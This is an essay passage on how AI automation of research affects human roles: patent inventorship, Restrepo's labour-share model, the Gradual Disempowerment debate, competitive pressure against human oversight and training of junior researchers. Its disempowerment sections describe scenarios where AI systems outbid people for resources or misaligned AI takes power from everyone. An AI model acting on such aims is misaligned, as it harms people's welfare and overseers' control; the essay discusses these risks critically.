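But a person can sign for a decision without having made it. In Mondaq's *USPTO issues superseding guidance on inventorship for AI assisted inventions*, one law firm interprets the patent guidance to mean that selecting AI results or writing insightful prompts "may now suffice" to make someone an inventor. Selecting results at least takes some judgement. If an AI system chose the disease, found the molecule and recommended it over the alternatives, perhaps nobody would qualify. The company would still have a strong incentive to name an employee, because it couldn't get a patent without a human inventor.

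The pope asks for more than the authorship rules can guarantee. A scientist who puts her name to hundreds of AI-written results a year is accountable for all of them, but she can't be well informed about most. If one harms somebody, she may take the blame for a mistake that nobody in her position could have caught. A well-insured company could compensate the victim even if no individual had exercised judgement, but that wouldn't meet the need for an explanation.

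Lawmakers can also change the rules. The patent office withdrew its previous guidance on AI after less than two years, though both the old and new versions required a human inventor. This role will last as long as governments and journals require it, and a single company can't abolish it by building a better model. But governments and journals can't easily make sure that the person who signs has thought about the decision.

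### Owning and benefiting

People don't need a job in research to benefit from it. A shareholder can own part of a drug company, and a patient can take its drugs, without knowing any chemistry. If AI did all the work, it could in principle still do it on people's behalf.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and *supplementary* if it can. He lists advancing science and making decisions as likely bottlenecks. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work.

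In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything that people do, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. A worker earns the value of the computing power that would replace her. If $60 of computing could choose a day's research problems as well as the head of a laboratory, nobody would pay her more than $60 a day to choose them. Her pay wouldn't fall to zero, because computing power would still be scarce and her work would free some of it for other uses.

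Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H is 100, the share falls as computing power grows:

| Computing power (Q) | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 1% |

Wages are the same in every row, but they make up a smaller share of the economy as the rest of it grows. If AI also speeds up science, better technology makes human work more valuable, so wages can rise, but labour's share still falls towards zero.

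Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could run an economy without AI, as they did before, and produce more than they were earning. This guarantee covers total wages, so individuals can still lose a great deal. It assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI drove up the price of land or energy, people might not be able to afford to go back to the old economy, though Restrepo thinks AI would probably expand the supply of such resources as well.

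He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but in his model "we would not be missed". Most income would go to the owners of computing power. He suggests redistributing it through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

Whether people could get such a share is a political question. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they might not. Economies and governments serve people today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, makes up about 70% of GDP. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to look after its citizens, and workers couldn't put pressure on it by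 going on strike.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

The same reasoning applies to the aims of research. A government that depends on healthy workers has a financial reason to fund medicine. If AI did their work, that reason would weaken, and patients would have to rely more on votes and goodwill.

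In reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the loss of wages but doubts that people would lose control of the economy. It points out that some people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. The more likely danger, it argues, is that a few people would end up with most of the power. Everyone could also lose power if AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its owners didn't share. The reply guesses that everyone losing power without misalignment is about ten times less likely than either of these dangers. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. These are rough notes, and they give no calculation for the tenfold guess.

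The reply makes a good case that somebody would remain in charge, but that is less comforting to the majority who own little capital. They would depend on transfers from a state that no longer needed their work, and even the owners of capital would depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Research might still serve human aims, but it would serve the aims of far fewer people than it does now.

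In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that would make things worse but leave out the resistance that would slow the decline. People who see their position getting worse can organise and force a change of course. Mathematicians have already begun to do this. Goedecke reports that almost five thousand of them, including 25 Fields Medal winners, signed a declaration against the current direction of AI in their field.

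Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but he doesn't show that they would succeed. They would have less leverage once their labour was no longer needed, so they would do better to secure rights to income and public services while employers and governments still need them.

### Human work for its own sake

People might also keep doing research because they value having people do it. The mathematicians' declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In *Fast math/slow math*, Antieau (2026) compares his kind of mathematics to the slow food movement. His favourite parts of the work include chasing a theorem that seems within reach and seeing a doctoral student's first result. Another is reading one paper over several months, and a machine can't understand the paper for him.

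People can value human work without holding AI back. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász says he wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he doesn't want to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

However, somebody would have to pay for it. Kasirzadeh describes a doctoral student's fear that mathematics will become a quaint craft, and crafts support relatively few people. Mathematics may be small enough to survive this way. According to Braverman, the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians, and Etingof and Gerovitch note that donors have endowed some mathematics posts with money that universities generally can't use for anything else. It is harder to imagine anyone paying for a large human-run drug programme if an AI-run one would produce better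 drugs.

People may also enjoy the work less once they know that a machine could do it. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who find meaning in producing something useful and in knowing that it depends on them. A machine that could credibly replace them weakens the second source of meaning, even if they keep their jobs.

Suppose a mathematician would accept a university post for $90,000, but only because being needed is worth another $20,000 to her. A developer has a machine that could do the work for $100,000, so hiring her is cheaper. If the developer demonstrates the machine in public, the mathematician may stop feeling needed and ask for $110,000. The machine is now cheaper, even though nobody has improved it. If the university raises her pay by only part of the $20,000 and she stays, she bears the rest of the loss. Gans concludes that a developer may profit from publicising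 a machine simply because this makes human work less attractive.

This result is theoretical and doesn't show how much real researchers value being needed. Some do seem to feel the loss when they aren't. The Anthropic employee who loses track of the work when everything breaks also says that on days when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

The loss probably wouldn't affect every part of the work equally. Antieau could enjoy reading a paper or teaching a student even if AI had proved every theorem involved. Looking for a new theorem might be less exciting if he could get the answer by asking AI for it.

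### The cost of slow decisions

Competition could weaken all of these roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that hand more control to AI. A company that waits for a person to approve its aims, check its results or sign for its decisions will be slower than one that doesn't. It may also have trouble attracting investors, and its shareholders would have a reason to sell. Paying people to do research for its own sake also adds to a company's costs.

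Slow decisions hold research back more when the work between them is short. If an experiment takes a day and a person takes another day to choose the next one, the laboratory runs half as many experiments as a rival that lets AI choose. If each experiment takes 30 days, the same delay means only about 3% fewer experiments. Competition should therefore push people out of small, frequent decisions first. A company could let its staff spend a week choosing the aims of a three-year programme and lose little by it, unless AI would have chosen much better aims.

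Competition is weaker for universities and public funders, which can survive for a long time without being the fastest. Where companies compete, governments could require all of them to keep a person involved in certain decisions, so none would be at a disadvantage for doing so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic about this, because only a few companies and countries lead in AI. But each country would have a reason to relax its rules if it thought another was getting ahead.

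### Learning judgement without junior work

All five roles also depend, to varying degrees, on people who understand research, most of whom learned by doing junior work. On the ladder Anthropic describes, employees first carry out tasks set by others and later decide what to work on. If agents do those tasks, a laboratory may have no reason to hire beginners, and without them it will eventually run out of people with the experience to choose what to research.

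This can start before AI is good enough to replace anyone. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment". If students and employers expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to spend years developing it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, told an audience at Berkeley that the students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. A student who believed him might reasonably choose another subject, even if he was wrong.

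In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics. He thinks the way academic institutions work could then cause human understanding to stall, and plausibly will if they don't adapt. But he also thinks people could come to understand mathematics more deeply than before, even as they become less necessary for producing it.

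Cheap agents could make judgement easier to learn. A doctoral student who used to see the outcome of two or three projects might see the outcome of fifty, and learn much sooner which kinds of problem work out. But she would miss some of what people learn by struggling with their own failed experiments, so she might get better at choosing problems without understanding why some work out and others don't. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, where students have to show that they understand the work.

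Universities could pay to train new researchers, but a company has less reason to. If it spends several years training a beginner whose work an agent could do, a rival can hire her as soon as she has good judgement. Each company would do better to hire people trained elsewhere, and none will notice a problem as long as there are enough experienced researchers. By the time those researchers retire, few people may be left who could train their successors.
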